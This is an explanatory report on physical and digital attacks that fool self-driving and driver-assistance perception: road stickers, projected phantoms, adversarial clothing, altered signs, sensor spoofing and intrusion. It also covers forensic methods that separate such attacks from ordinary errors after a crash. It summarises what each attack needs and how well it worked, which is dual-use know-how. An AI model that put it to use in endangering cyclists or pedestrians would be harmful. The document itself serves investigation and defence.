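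An attacker on a road cannot adjust every pixel of the camera image separately and usually controls only one area, such as a sticker or a poster. The pattern has to keep working as the car approaches and the light changes, so physical attacks tend to use bold patterns. These leave visible evidence, though a passer-by may mistake it for dirt or an advertisement.

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's inner workings. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks that knowledge and typically designs the pattern against a public model, hoping that it also works on the unknown one in the car. Most manufacturers keep their software closed, so black-box results are usually the better guide to what an outsider could do.

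Most published attack success rates were measured on a model alone rather than on a whole car. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues started with 9,748 search results, kept 1,125 after filtering by venue, and ended with 21 papers that traced an attack to a failure of the whole vehicle. Their filters were strict, so these counts understate how common such tests are.

| Effect on the car | What the attacker needs | Most realistic test described below | What may remain |
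|---|---|---|---|
| Hides a person | Control of clothing or a nearby object, and a similar detector to design against | Simulator using detection rates from real video | The garment or object |
| Creates a false object | A projector or screen in the camera's view, but little knowledge of the software | Commercial car | Frames in the car's video, logs from the screen |
| Shifts the lane | Access to the road surface, and detailed knowledge of the software for subtler versions | Commercial car | Stickers, paint or glue on the road |
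| Changes a sign | Access to a sign or a nearby advertisement | Several commercial cars | The altered sign or poster |
| Blinds or spoofs a sensor | Equipment near the car and knowledge of its sensors | Lidar hardware, and simulated effects on camera images | Distorted data from one sensor |
| Alters data inside the car | Access to the car's software or network | Commercial car | Changed files, odd messages, access logs |

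### Hiding a person

A printed pattern on clothing can keep a detector from finding the wearer. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) studied how such patterns affect the whole driving system, starting with altered stop signs.

In one study of attacks on stop signs, researchers filmed the signs from a real road and measured how often detectors found them at distances from 45 metres down to 4. They then gave a simulated car the same detection rates and let it drive at 25, 30 and 35 mph with tracking, planning and control software. The detectors missed the sign about 45% of the time on average across five attacks, and 71% of the time under the strongest, but the car never crossed the stop line.

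The patterns worked best from far away, where the car could miss a sign at first and still detect it in time to stop. At 30 mph, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 15 and 20 metres, one of the attacked detectors still found the sign in 90% of frames, which was enough for the tracker to keep following it.

Attacks that fool a detector can also change how the car drives. When the researchers redesigned the patterns to work at the distances where the car has to decide whether to stop, the car crossed the stop line in about 70% of runs on average. One of the original attacks also succeeded in up to half of the runs when they changed the tracker and brake settings. An attack that fails on one car may therefore work on another with the same detector.

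The T-shirt pattern did more harm from the start. These are the collision rates with a simulated pedestrian, averaged over three detectors:

| Speed | Original pattern | Redesigned pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 7% | 57% |
| 30 mph | 53% | 93% |
| 35 mph | 80% | 97% |

The averages over all speeds are 47% and 82%. A faster car has to detect the pedestrian from further away, where the pattern works better. But the results include no runs with a plain shirt, so some of the collisions at 35 mph might have happened anyway. The researchers also applied the pattern to video digitally and did not test a commercial car.

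Adding lidar does not necessarily prevent deliberate fooling. *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tian, Ding and colleagues, 2025) describes work by Cao and others in which driving software that used both lidar and cameras failed to detect objects with altered shapes and crashed.

The main physical trace is the patterned garment or object. The car's record of detected objects would include people nearby but not the victim. The victim might appear in it only in the last few metres, because the tested patterns mostly stopped working at close range. The record can look the same when the car simply detects a small or distant person late.

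### Creating a false object

In *Phantom of the ADAS* (2020), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues showed that advanced driver-assistance systems (ADAS) can mistake a flat image for a real object, and that an attacker needs no knowledge of the car's software to cause this. When they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, a Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked from 18 to 14 mph. In another test, they added a stop sign to an advertisement on a digital billboard for a fraction of a second, and Autopilot stopped the car in the middle of the road. A Mobileye 630, a camera unit that warns drivers but does not steer, also gave false notifications.

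The Tesla's radar and ultrasonic sensors did not detect the projected pedestrian. The researchers suspect that the software follows a "better safe than sorry" policy and accepts objects that only the camera detects. This is reasonable because ignoring a real pedestrian is usually worse than stopping for a picture. A car that relies on cameras alone has no radar reading to check the image against.

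Most of these results involve braking rather than swerving. But an earlier version of the work, also titled *Phantom of the ADAS*, reports that phantoms could make a car steer into the oncoming lane, which is much closer to swerving toward a cyclist.

Nassi and colleagues claim that phantom attacks leave no evidence at the scene. This may be true of the road, but a camera must capture a phantom to be fooled by it, so the car's video may show it. A very brief phantom would appear in only a few frames. A hacked billboard may also have logs of what it displayed.

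The researchers also built a phantom detector that checks an object's light, context, surface and depth. It caught 99.4% of phantoms in their tests with no false alarms. An examiner can check the same four features in saved frames. For example, the texture of the asphalt may show through a projected pedestrian's clothes.

### Shifting the lane

#### The Keen Security Lab stickers

The best-known test of this kind on a commercial car is *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Keen Security Lab, part of the Chinese technology company Tencent. The lab put stickers on a road that made a Tesla on Autopilot enter the oncoming lane.

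The test had important limits. *Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020) notes that the stickers imitated lane lines on a stretch of road that had none. The lab also had root access (full control) to the Autopilot computer, according to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *Adversarial Machine Learning against Tesla's Autopilot*. An outsider would have to work without that access. The software dates from 2018, so the result is weak evidence of how a current version of FSD would respond.

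Tesla replied that this was "not a real-world concern" because a driver can easily override Autopilot. The reply addresses only whether an attentive driver could recover, not whether the software misread the road. With a cyclist alongside, the driver may have only about a second to react.

#### The road-surface study

Sato and colleagues attacked OpenPilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners can install in ordinary cars, on roads that already had lane lines. They used a pattern that resembled stains on a road repair and assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the software.

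A single fooled frame does almost nothing, because OpenPilot limits how quickly the steering can change. At 45 mph, one frame can move the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The pattern therefore has to keep working over many frames, even though the camera's view changes as the car drifts. The researchers tested this in four ways:

| Test | What was real | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 80 scenarios from recorded drives | Camera footage and OpenPilot software | At least 97.5% success, in about 0.9 seconds on average |
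| Miniature road | Printed pattern, camera and software | Software requested 24.5 degrees of left steering, against 0.9 degrees right without the pattern |
| Driving simulator | OpenPilot software | Car hit a barrier or an oncoming truck in every run |
| Toyota Camry on a quiet road | Car, road and cardboard obstacles | Car hit the boxes in all 10 runs |

In the Camry test, the researchers fed false lane data directly into the software and put nothing on the road. They acknowledge that no test combined a full-size pattern with a moving car. The Camry test is still good evidence of what happens once the lane estimate is wrong. The car's automatic emergency braking never activated, and its collision warning sounded in only five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

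An attack on a local road counted as successful if it made the car drift 0.285 metres sideways, enough for a centred car to leave its lane. This is less than a quarter of the 1.2-metre gap in the earlier near-miss example, so a successful attack would not always reach a cyclist. But the car would keep drifting if nobody corrected it, and the researchers assumed a driver takes 2.5 seconds to react.

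#### Black lines and end-to-end models

Much simpler markings can affect an end-to-end network. In *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, Garimella and colleagues (2019) painted black lines on roads in a simulator. Right turns were the easiest to disrupt, while driving straight was fairly robust. Their analysis suggests that the network partly mistook the lines for a kerb or barrier usually seen in left turns, so it steered sharply left when it should have turned right. With a more efficient search, they also found lines that made the car follow a route they had chosen.

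#### What stays on the road

All of these attacks leave material on the road until someone removes it. The material may look like skid marks or a repair, so an investigator should ask the road authority whether it has a record of work there. Glue residue can show where a sticker was. Other cars with the same software probably drove over the spot, and their data may show a similar drift.

### Changing a sign

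*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claims the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system. The attack used altered speed limit signs and required no inside knowledge of the software. Later tests on more cars suggest that an attack that works on one system does not easily work on others.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from four commercial car models in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented in February 2025. The attacks had no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack method. The papers that introduced these attacks had reported an average success rate of 51.6% against unfamiliar recognition models. But some attacks worked every time against one function of one car, so an investigator can't rule out deliberate fooling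 without testing the car model involved.

One likely reason for the failures is that commercial systems commonly remember a sign once they have detected it, until the car passes it. To hide the sign, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. To create a false sign, it needs to succeed only once. If each of *n* moments has an independent chance *p* of success, the overall chances are

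hiding: *p*ⁿ  creating: 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.5 and *n* = 5, hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and creating about 97%. In practice, the moments aren't independent, because the same pattern in the same light tends to fail repeatedly, but the difference remains large. When the researchers recalculated earlier results to account for this memory, some attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less.

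A car can safely store a sign's position because the sign doesn't move. This protection probably doesn't extend to cyclists, because they do move. Ordinary trackers typically drop an object within three seconds of last detecting it.

*bAdvertisement* (2022) describes hiding a false road sign in a printed advertisement, such as one on the back of a bus. A Mobileye 630 PRO read it as a real sign because the unit did not consider colour or context. The same paper shows a Tesla mistaking a Burger King sign for a stop sign, so a misread advertisement alone is not evidence of deliberate fooling.

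Attacks on signs mainly affect speed and stopping, so they are a poor explanation for a car that turned toward a bicycle. An altered sign usually stays in place for investigators to photograph, but an advertisement on a bus may be miles away within the hour, and finding it may require the bus company's records.

### Blinding or spoofing a sensor

Some attacks target the sensor hardware instead of the scene. Chen and colleagues trace lidar spoofing to a 2015 study by Petit and others, who used low-cost laser equipment to add false objects to a car's picture of its surroundings. The attacker must have equipment within range of the car and match the sensor's signals.

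Cameras have similar weaknesses. *AD$^2$* (2026) examines sound that disturbs a camera's image stabiliser and blurs the picture, and electromagnetic interference that adds coloured strips to it. The researchers simulated the blur in software instead of attacking a camera, so their tests show how a driving model handles a damaged image but don't measure how easily someone could cause the damage from the roadside.

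These attacks may leave nothing at the scene, but they can leave distinctive signs in the sensor data. It is unusual for one camera to blur while the others stay sharp and the car rides smoothly, or for coloured strips to begin and end abruptly. The electromagnetic interference enters between the part that captures the image and the part that processes it, so comparing data from both points could locate it, if the car stores both.

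Many accidental faults can resemble deliberate blinding. A damaged lens or loose cable can also affect a single camera. Tian and colleagues list 16 types of camera fault and note that an oncoming car's high beams can overwhelm a lidar's detector. More than 60% of the safety violations that such faults caused in their simulations recurred in tests with a real automated vehicle.

### Altering data inside the car

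Keen Security Lab also steered the Tesla with a wireless gamepad by breaking into the Autopilot computer and sending steering commands through it. This worked even when the driver had not switched Autopilot on, and it did not require any change to the scene or any fault in the cameras.

The Register (2019) reports that Tesla had apparently patched the security flaws. Tesla said it fixed the main weakness in 2017 and released another update in 2018, both before the lab reported this research. Such patches make it harder to break into the car's computer but don't prevent stickers from fooling the lane-reading software.

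An attack from inside the car leaves only digital traces, and the attacker may be able to erase some of them. A copy of the drive on the manufacturer's servers can be especially valuable, as long as the car uploaded it before the attacker changed anything.

### The newest tests

Tests from 2026 focus more on end-to-end networks like the one in recent versions of FSD. *Off the Rails* (2026) applied physical-style patches to planners in a benchmark built from recorded drives. On one drive, the collision rate of two planners rose from 16.7% to 33.3%. For one of them, the rate of dangerously short times to collision rose from 4.9% to 22.8%.

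On that drive, the patches never made a car leave the road or enter the wrong lane. They mostly caused frontal collisions, which fits a failure to avoid someone ahead better than a swerve. But a car can swerve a metre toward a cyclist while staying in its lane, and neither measure would detect that.

*Beyond Crash* describes an attack on steering. The researchers programmed a physical test vehicle always to go straight, then showed it a series of patches on a phone screen. The steering changed with each patch, and the vehicle completed the full sequence of directions in both test environments. In a real case, steering that changes with the image on a nearby screen would be a strong clue to deliberate fooling, even if someone later switched off the screen.

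Neither study used a production car, so the four-model sign test is still a better guide to commercial cars than these newer results, although it covers only signs.

### The painted wall

Fooling a car requires no calculation. In March 2025, the YouTuber Mark Rober published a video in which a Tesla Model Y drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road ahead. A second car, equipped with lidar, stopped in front of the wall.

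The painted wall can fool a camera because, from one viewpoint, a flat painting can send nearly the same light to the lens as the road it depicts. As the car approaches, the painting's perspective no longer fits the surroundings, and software that compares successive frames might detect the mismatch. Lidar measures the distance to the surface directly, so the painting has little effect on it.

Critics objected that Rober had used Autopilot, so his test didn't show how FSD would perform. They also pointed out that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before impact, and Rober released more footage to show that he had engaged it. If Autopilot switched off only in the last fraction of a second, it had already failed to brake in time, so the objection about FSD is more important.

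Another YouTuber later repeated the test with FSD. An older Model Y reportedly failed to stop for the wall, while a Cybertruck with newer hardware stopped. With so few runs, the difference could come from the software, the cameras or the painting. Still, the results suggest that a finding for one Tesla shouldn't be applied to all of them.

### Traffic cones and other obstructions

In 2023, activists in San Francisco kept driverless Cruise and Waymo cars from moving by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. This was deliberate interference but not fooling in the sense used here, because there really was an object on the car and stopping was a sensible response.

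Covering a camera is a less clear case. Tape over a lens blocks information without creating a false reading, so it resembles dirt more than a phantom pedestrian. The records should show one blocked area that moves with the car, perhaps with a warning about the camera. The distinction between obstruction and fooling matters when people count "attacks on self-driving cars", because a total that includes incidents with cones is a poor measure of how often anyone has deceived a car's perception.

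### Attacks on public roads

The attacks described above come from researchers and demonstrators. None of them is a confirmed malicious attack on perception that harmed or endangered a cyclist or pedestrian on a public road.

The most direct statements on whether such attacks happen are old. Nassi, Nassi and colleagues (2020) wrote in January 2020 that nobody had yet encountered attacks of this kind "in the wild", and suggested that the risk of exposing their identity deterred attackers. In 2019 Tesla said it had never seen a customer affected by any of Keen Security Lab's research, but that statement covers only one group's methods.

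An absence of reports is weak evidence that no attacks have happened, because someone has to recognise an attack before they can report it. A police officer at a crash has little reason to collect a stained road patch, and most of the vehicle data stays with the manufacturer. If investigators recognise each attack with probability *q*, the chance that they recognise none of *k* attacks is (1 − *q*)^*k*. If *q* is 2%, there is about a two in three chance that 20 attacks would all go unrecognised.

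There are also reasons to think such attacks are rare. The subtler ones require knowledge of software that manufacturers keep secret, and most of the attempts on commercial sign readers failed. Someone who prepares a road surface also can't easily choose which car will drive over it or whether a cyclist will be there then. It therefore makes sense to consider ordinary explanations for a particular crash first, while still searching for a trigger.

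### The typical signature

A deliberate attack usually depends on one place, object or moment. A pattern on the road affects cars only where it lies, a pattern on a T-shirt affects them wherever the wearer goes, and a projection works only while the projector is on. The failure should stop when the cause is gone, and cars with the same software should still drive normally on similar roads. Ordinary roadside objects can cause failures that are limited in the same way, so traces of an attack also matter, such as a pattern with no evident purpose, glue where a sticker used to be, or a file that doesn't match the manufacturer's release.

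Some attacks would leave very little:

| Attack | At the scene afterwards | Where evidence may survive |
|---|---|---|
| Projection that someone has switched off | Nothing | The car's video, other dashcams |
| Brief image on a billboard | An ordinary billboard | A few video frames, the billboard's logs |
| Patterned clothing or a poster that someone has removed | Nothing, or traces of glue | Video, witnesses, earlier photographs |
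| Laser, sound or electromagnetic interference | Nothing | Raw sensor data |
| Commands from inside the car | Nothing | Network logs, copies on the manufacturer's servers |
| Poisoned training data | The object that sets off the error, which may look ordinary | Training records, tests with the same object on other cars |

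## Deciding between an error and an attack

A car's records can show that the software missed a clearly visible cyclist without showing whether someone caused the error. No single test can determine this in every case, so an investigator must run several and combine the results. The tests below start with the evidence that disappears soonest. They apply once the vehicle's records have established that the software, not the driver, started the turn.

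### Search the scene

Investigators can search the scene for anything near the road that could have been a trigger. The search should cover everything the cameras had in view in the seconds before the failure. This area can be large, since a car at 25 mph travels 56 metres in five seconds.

Almost any street has an odd marking somewhere, so investigators can compare the crash site with a similar stretch nearby where cars drive normally. If the same sticker is on every lamp post there, finding it at the crash site is little evidence of an attack. Even a pattern plainly designed to fool a detector may have had no effect on the car, as in the first stop-sign tests by Wang and colleagues.

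Finding nothing can mislead too, because some attacks leave nothing at the scene.

### Compare the sensors

If the camera detected a pedestrian where radar and lidar registered nothing, the pedestrian may have been a projection or a picture. Video from a passing bus can show whether a real person stood there. Comparing these records separates real objects from false ones, but it provides little evidence of intent, since a camera can also mistake an ordinary shadow for a person.

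Many cars have no radar or lidar to check against their cameras, but an investigator can still compare cameras whose views overlap. Interference with one camera should leave the others unaffected, while a figure projected onto the road appears in all of them. Agreement between cameras therefore makes a fault in one camera less likely, but doesn't rule out a trick in the scene.

Finding a natural cause can also end the search too early. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) tested an altered stop sign by itself and then with severe sun glare, and reports that detection became erratic both times. An investigator who found the glare in the second case might never look closely at the sign.

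### Check the software and network

File hashes and network logs help distinguish an intrusion into the car's computers from events outside the car. A hash mismatch doesn't prove an intrusion, because a failed update or an owner's modification can also change a file. An intruder may also have erased the logs, so a clean result doesn't rule out an intrusion.

Comparing the steering command that the driving software produced with the one that reached the steering shows whether something changed the command on the way. The cause of a change could be an intruder or a safety limiter working as designed, so the investigator needs the limiter's settings.

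### Replay the recording

If replaying the recorded sensor data on the same software version reproduces the wrong estimate, the data and software are enough to explain the failure, without a forged command or a temporary hardware fault. But replay can't distinguish an ordinary error from an attack in the scene, because the recording would also contain any pattern an attacker had placed there.

A real failure may not recur in a replay, and one reason is timing. In the car, many programs share a processor that may be hot or busy, and a camera frame may arrive late or not at all. A replay on a workstation can deliver every frame on schedule, so the fault disappears. Suppose the planner used a frame that was 0.2 seconds old while the car was gaining on a cyclist at 6.2 metres per second. The cyclist would be about 1.2 metres closer than the planner estimated, but each recorded image would look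 normal.

Some test set-ups exclude timing faults by design. Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *AD²*, used a simulator that pauses until the driving software responds, so a late response can't cause a crash there. A slow test computer can also add delays that the car never had. To limit this, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Adversaries*, ran the simulator and the driving software on separate machines and repeated each failure at least three times. To investigate a crash, the engineer should use the car's own type of computer and replay each frame at its logged arrival time, leaving gaps where frames were missing.

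A recording also can't react to new steering, so once the replayed software steers differently from the car, the images no longer match where the car would be. The replay is most reliable up to the first wrong estimate. A simulator can redraw the scene as the car moves, but it may miss a failure that occurs only under specific conditions. The harmful perception errors that Sadeghi and colleagues found were isolated from one another, so if the reconstruction is slightly off, the simulated car could pass the cyclist safely.

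When investigators cannot replay an incident, software can still help them rank the possible causes. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) describes a method for heavy vehicles that uses only the incident recording. Investigators can use its ranking to decide where to look first, but only an experiment can show that the failure would not have happened without the suspected cause.

### Remove the suspected trigger

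The next step is to replay the recording with one object masked or removed. If the failure stops, that object probably triggered it.

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) automates this kind of test for simulated accidents. In one accident, a car running LAV, an open-source driving system, stopped in the middle of a roundabout because of a red truck ahead. LAV estimates the probability that it should brake and brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. The truck looked enough like a red traffic light to keep the estimate at around 0.2. When the researchers removed the truck and changed nothing else, the car drove through.

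Nobody had painted the truck red to stop a car, but removing it would have had the same effect if a saboteur had parked it there. A successful removal test is therefore good evidence that an object triggered the failure, but almost no evidence that anyone intended it to.

An object in the scene can contribute to an accident without being the only cause, so an investigator who varies only the scene will miss any causes in the software. Raising LAV's braking threshold to 0.5 let the car through with the truck still there. In another accident, Apollo, the automated driving system of the Chinese company Baidu, hit a car moving at 0.98 metres per second because its software treated anything slower than 0.99 as stationary. Either making the other car slightly faster or lowering the threshold prevented the collision.

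Three precautions make the test more reliable. The engineer should keep the drive up to the failure nearly unchanged, as Feng and colleagues required, since any change that makes the car stop early will also prevent the crash. The engineer should also mask an equally large area of plain road, to check whether the editing itself changes the result, and run enough replays. If the failure occurs in only a fifth of replays with the object present, five replays without it would all avoid the failure about a third of the time even if the object had no effect (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). It takes 14 replays to bring that chance below 5%.

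Tian and colleagues made the same comparison for sensor faults by running each scenario with and without a fault, such as raindrops on the lens. If a car breaks a rule even with clean sensors, the raindrops don't explain the violation.

Comparing a failed run with a clean one can also locate the faulty part of the software. Feng and colleagues measured how much the messages between modules differed in the two runs. Runs can differ even when the set-up is identical, so they used the difference in the first few seconds as a baseline and looked for the module where it jumped first. In Apollo, this cut the number of settings they had to search by about 86%.

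The method has succeeded mostly on easy cases. The researchers simulated all 144 accidents, which covered 12 types, because companies rarely release data on real ones. For two types, they could identify the object that triggered the crash but no setting that would have prevented it. With an end-to-end network, the method can find only the triggering object.

### Return to the place

Testing a real car on the real road avoids the doubts about edited images. The test car should have the same hardware and software version as the car that failed, and the road should be closed, with a dummy in place of the cyclist.

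If the car fails with the object in place and drives normally without it, the object is probably a trigger for that car. But a change in light between runs can produce the same result. Ten runs with the object followed by ten without it might take an hour, during which the sun moves about 15 degrees. Alternating runs with and without the object largely removes this problem.

Returning to the scene is less useful once someone has moved the object, because a pattern that caused an error from one angle may fail to do so when the investigator puts it back a few centimetres away. A software update may also have fixed the fault, so a car that now passes safely doesn't show how the earlier version behaved.

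### Search the fleet

The manufacturer may be able to search data from thousands of cars for the same failure. Two useful comparisons are with other cars at the same place and with cars running the same software version at similar places.

| Other cars at the same place | Same software at similar places | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | Fails | Ordinary error with a common trigger |
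| Fail | Works | Something peculiar to the place, either accidental or deliberate |
| Work | Fails | Ordinary error that needs certain light, traffic or timing |
| Work | Works | Rare scene, brief attack, or a fault or intrusion in one car |

When the failures happen in only one place, the date they began is especially useful. If cars passed the spot without trouble until a Tuesday and drifted from then on, something changed there on or around that Tuesday. The road authority's records may show that a crew repaired the surface that morning.

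Recurrence doesn't completely rule out an attack. Someone could put the same sticker in twenty places, and poisoned training data could affect a whole fleet. A search can also miss failures, because drivers may correct the car before it does anything that triggers saving or uploading data.

### Harmless objects that act like an attack

The fleet test depends on telling peculiar places from ordinary ones, and ordinary street furniture can make that difficult. Sun and colleagues built TrashFuzz, a program that places bins, benches, trees and hydrants along a simulated road. Every layout must follow 12 rules taken from Singapore's public guidelines and waste companies' advice. For example, bins must be at least half a metre apart, and trees at least 3 metres from a lamp post. The program then repeatedly moves the objects to bring Apollo closer to breaking a traffic law.

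Apollo broke 15 of the 24 Chinese traffic laws that the researchers could test. It sometimes classified a bin as a pedestrian or a bicycle, and it could mistake two neighbouring bins for a vehicle. Most layouts made the car hesitate or stay still. The most dangerous overloaded the traffic-light recognition software, which then reported green when the light was red. The camera images and lidar data looked normal.

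Removing the bins in such a case would restore correct driving, just as removing an attacker's patch would. Sun and colleagues call their method an attack because their program chose the layouts, but a waste crew could leave bins in the same positions by chance. An attacker could also use bins instead of a printed pattern, and a search for odd objects would then find nothing.

The study doesn't show how common such layouts are on real streets, because it used an older version of Apollo in a simulator and searched for layouts that caused trouble. The researchers divided the 24 laws into 82 specific violations. Apollo committed an average of 7 even with no objects added, about 13 with one object, and about 20 with seven. An investigator who finds a suspicious row of bins should therefore test the same street without the bins before blaming them.

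### Fingerprints from small test cars

If attacks left distinctive patterns in a car's logs, software might recognise them without all this work. Researchers at Cal Poly Pomona tested the idea in *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*. They let a small robot car drive normally for 5 seconds, attacked it for 8 seconds, and repeated each attack ten times. These are the average results for some of the attacks:

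| Attack | Steering deviation | Processing time | Frame rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.018 | – | – |
| Steering command changed after the network produced it | 0.723 | +2% | Almost unchanged |
| Camera image altered by repeated calculation | 0.419 | +3,360% | −69% |
| Camera frames dropped | 0.083 | +25% | −75% |
| False lane lines projected onto the road | 0.274 | −7% | +4% |

The averages are easy to tell apart. Dropped frames slowed the system but barely affected the steering, while a changed command affected the steering but barely slowed the system. Individual runs varied more than these averages suggest. For the changed command, the standard deviation was 0.708, almost as large as the average.

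These fingerprints can't be applied to road crashes, mainly because the researchers compared attacks only with normal driving, not with ordinary errors. The projected lane lines, the closest match to an attack through the scene, made the steering wrong but left the computer running normally. A tar seam that the software mistook for a lane line would probably produce the same pattern.

The most striking sign of an attack, a huge rise in processing time, also depends on where the attacker was. The researchers assumed that the attacker had already broken into the car, and they calculated the altered images on the car's own computer while it drove, which caused the rise. Someone who prints a patch does the calculation beforehand, so the car's computer does no extra work.

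The cars were very different from those on the road. Each steered by a single camera, in controlled light, at 1 to 2 metres per second (roughly 2 to 4 mph). Above 3 metres per second, normal driving was so unsteady that the effects of attacks were harder to distinguish. The researchers acknowledge that the results may not transfer to larger vehicles with several kinds of sensor. In a real case, a sudden jump in processing time would still be a good reason to examine the car's computer, although overheating could also cause one.

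### Attack detectors

Other researchers have built software that checks whether what a car perceives is consistent. Man, Muller and colleagues (2023), in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, compare an object's label with its motion. If the detector labels something a person but its outline moves like a car's, the software raises an alarm. *VOGUES*, from 2024, reconstructs the parts of an object and checks whether they behave consistently over time. *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (2023) describes a check for conflicts between the maps of occupied space made by vehicles that share lidar data. Sahu and colleagues trained a network to compare images from overlapping cameras and successive frames.

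| Detector | Attacks detected | False alarms | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man and colleagues | 96% in real-world tests | At most 5% | Weaker against attackers who try to evade it |
| *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* | About 90% | Under 3% | Also reacts to ordinary perception faults |
| *VOGUES* | 96.8% | 3.3% | An attacker who knows of it can try a much stronger attack |
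| Sahu and colleagues | 100% | 0% | Simulator only, on the same three kinds of attack it learned from |

The perfect score in the last row comes from a limited test. The detector raised no false alarms on 1,780 clean samples, but its true false-alarm rate could still be up to about 0.17% (roughly 3 divided by 1,780). At 20 frames a second, that would be about 120 false alarms an hour. The clean images had no added glare or dirt, so the test didn't measure whether the detector could tell these from an attack. The attackers also didn't know about the detector. When attackers also tried to evade Man and colleagues' label-and-movement check, its detection rate fell to 85.6%.

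The bigger problem for an investigator is that most of these detectors look for inconsistency, which ordinary errors also produce. A check that compares labels with movement might well have flagged the changing labels in the Tempe crash, though nobody had attacked the car. The detector for shared lidar data is meant to find both attacks and ordinary faults.

A consistency check can also miss the most important failure here, the loss of a single cyclist. *All Vehicles Can Lie* (2026) compares the sets of objects that a system detects in two successive frames. It divides the number of objects in both frames by the number in either. This score is normally around 0.8 and often falls below 0.3 under the digital attacks the paper tested. But if a system tracks ten objects and loses only the cyclist, the score is 0.9, which is higher than normal. If glare hides eight of the ten, the score is 0.2,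 which looks like an attack.

*A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes small shifts in an object's detected outline that mislead the forecast of its movement. These shifts are harder for consistency checks to catch than a person who vanishes or changes label, so the other tests are worth running whether or not a check raises an alarm.

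### Weighing the results together

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine findings of different strength. The investigator starts with the odds of an attack against an ordinary error before looking at the evidence. Each finding then multiplies those odds by a factor:

factor = probability of the finding if it was an attack / probability of the finding if it was an error

A factor above 1 favours an attack, and one below 1 favours an error. The numbers in the following examples are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for real crashes. Both examples start with odds of 1 to 10,000 for an attack.

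In case A, a search finds no odd object (factor 0.1), and the same failure recurs elsewhere (factor 0.01):

1/10,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1/10,000,000

The odds of an attack are now 1 to 10 million. TrashFuzz suggests that the factor of 0.1 may be too low, since an attacker could use ordinary bins. Replacing it with 1 still leaves odds of 1 to 1 million, so the conclusion hardly depends on this factor.

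In case B, the search finds an odd pattern on the road (factor 20). Removing it restores correct behaviour (factor 5), and footage shows someone placing it just before the car arrived (factor 500):

1/10,000 × 20 × 5 × 500 = 5

The odds are now 5 to 1 in favour of an attack, or a probability of about 83%. The removal test gets the smallest factor because an innocent trigger would pass it too. The footage gets the largest, but it could still show a street artist or someone mending the road.

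The starting odds have a large effect on case B:

| Starting odds (illustrative) | Odds after the evidence in case B | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | 500 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 1 to 10,000 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 1 to 1 million | 1 to 20 | 5% |

Two careful people can therefore agree on all the evidence and still disagree about whether a failure was an attack. Starting odds of an attack of 1 to 100 might suit a road where someone has threatened to sabotage cars. For a random street, even 1 to 10,000 may be too high, given the lack of confirmed cases.

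Multiplying the factors also assumes that the findings are independent. More exactly, once we suppose that it was an attack, one finding must not make another more or less likely, and the same must hold if we suppose that it was an error. Case B probably breaks this assumption. If someone placed a pattern on the road, a search was likely to find a pattern there, whatever the person's reason. If the footage makes the discovery of the pattern certain under both explanations, the pattern adds nothing and its factor becomes 1:

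1/10,000 × 1 × 5 × 500 = 1/4

The odds shift from 5 to 1 in favor of an attack to 4 to 1 against it. To avoid counting the same fact twice, the investigator should judge how surprising each new finding is given everything already known.

The same arithmetic applies to a detector's alarm. At the average rates in the table, an alarm from VOGUES would multiply the odds of an attack by 96.8/3.3, or about 29. That would raise odds of 1 to 10,000 to only about 1 to 340. Even this factor is too high, because an ordinary error bad enough to cause a crash is more likely than normal driving to set off an alarm.

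The calculation also considers only two explanations, an error and an attack. If the driver may have turned the wheel, the odds of one against the other don't show how likely either is.

### A veer toward a cyclist, with and without logs

In a hypothetical case, a car using a Level 2 system is doing 25 mph at dusk when it moves right, toward a cyclist. The driver pulls it back. The road has a dark rectangular patch with a pale edge that runs at a slight angle to the lane.

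#### With full logs

The software started the right turn, since it requested the turn while the torque from the driver's hands was near zero. The object list has the cyclist in the correct place, but the lane edge jumps 0.9 metres to the right when the patch comes into view, and the planned path follows it. The steering received the command the software sent, and the installed files match the manufacturer's release.

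An engineer replays the drive ten times with the original timing, and the detected lane edge jumps every time. It never jumps when the engineer masks the patch, but it still does when the engineer masks an equal area of plain asphalt instead. The patch is the trigger, but the investigator still doesn't know whether anyone meant to cause the veer.

Fleet data and public records can show whether a car drifted because of an ordinary error or an attack. Suppose city records show that a crew filled a hole at the site on 3 October, and other cars have drifted there since. Suppose also that cars with the same software drift at similar repairs in other towns. The investigator can then treat an ordinary error as established.

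An attack becomes likely if the city has no record of any work, cars drive normally over similar repairs elsewhere, and the patch turns out to be a printed sheet glued to the road, with a fine pattern that no repair needs. To confirm it, the investigator would have to find out who glued the sheet down and what they wanted it to do.

#### With video only

Now suppose the only evidence is a passenger's phone clip. It shows the car moving right and a hand pulling the wheel about a third of a second later. It also shows the patch, but not the car's screen.

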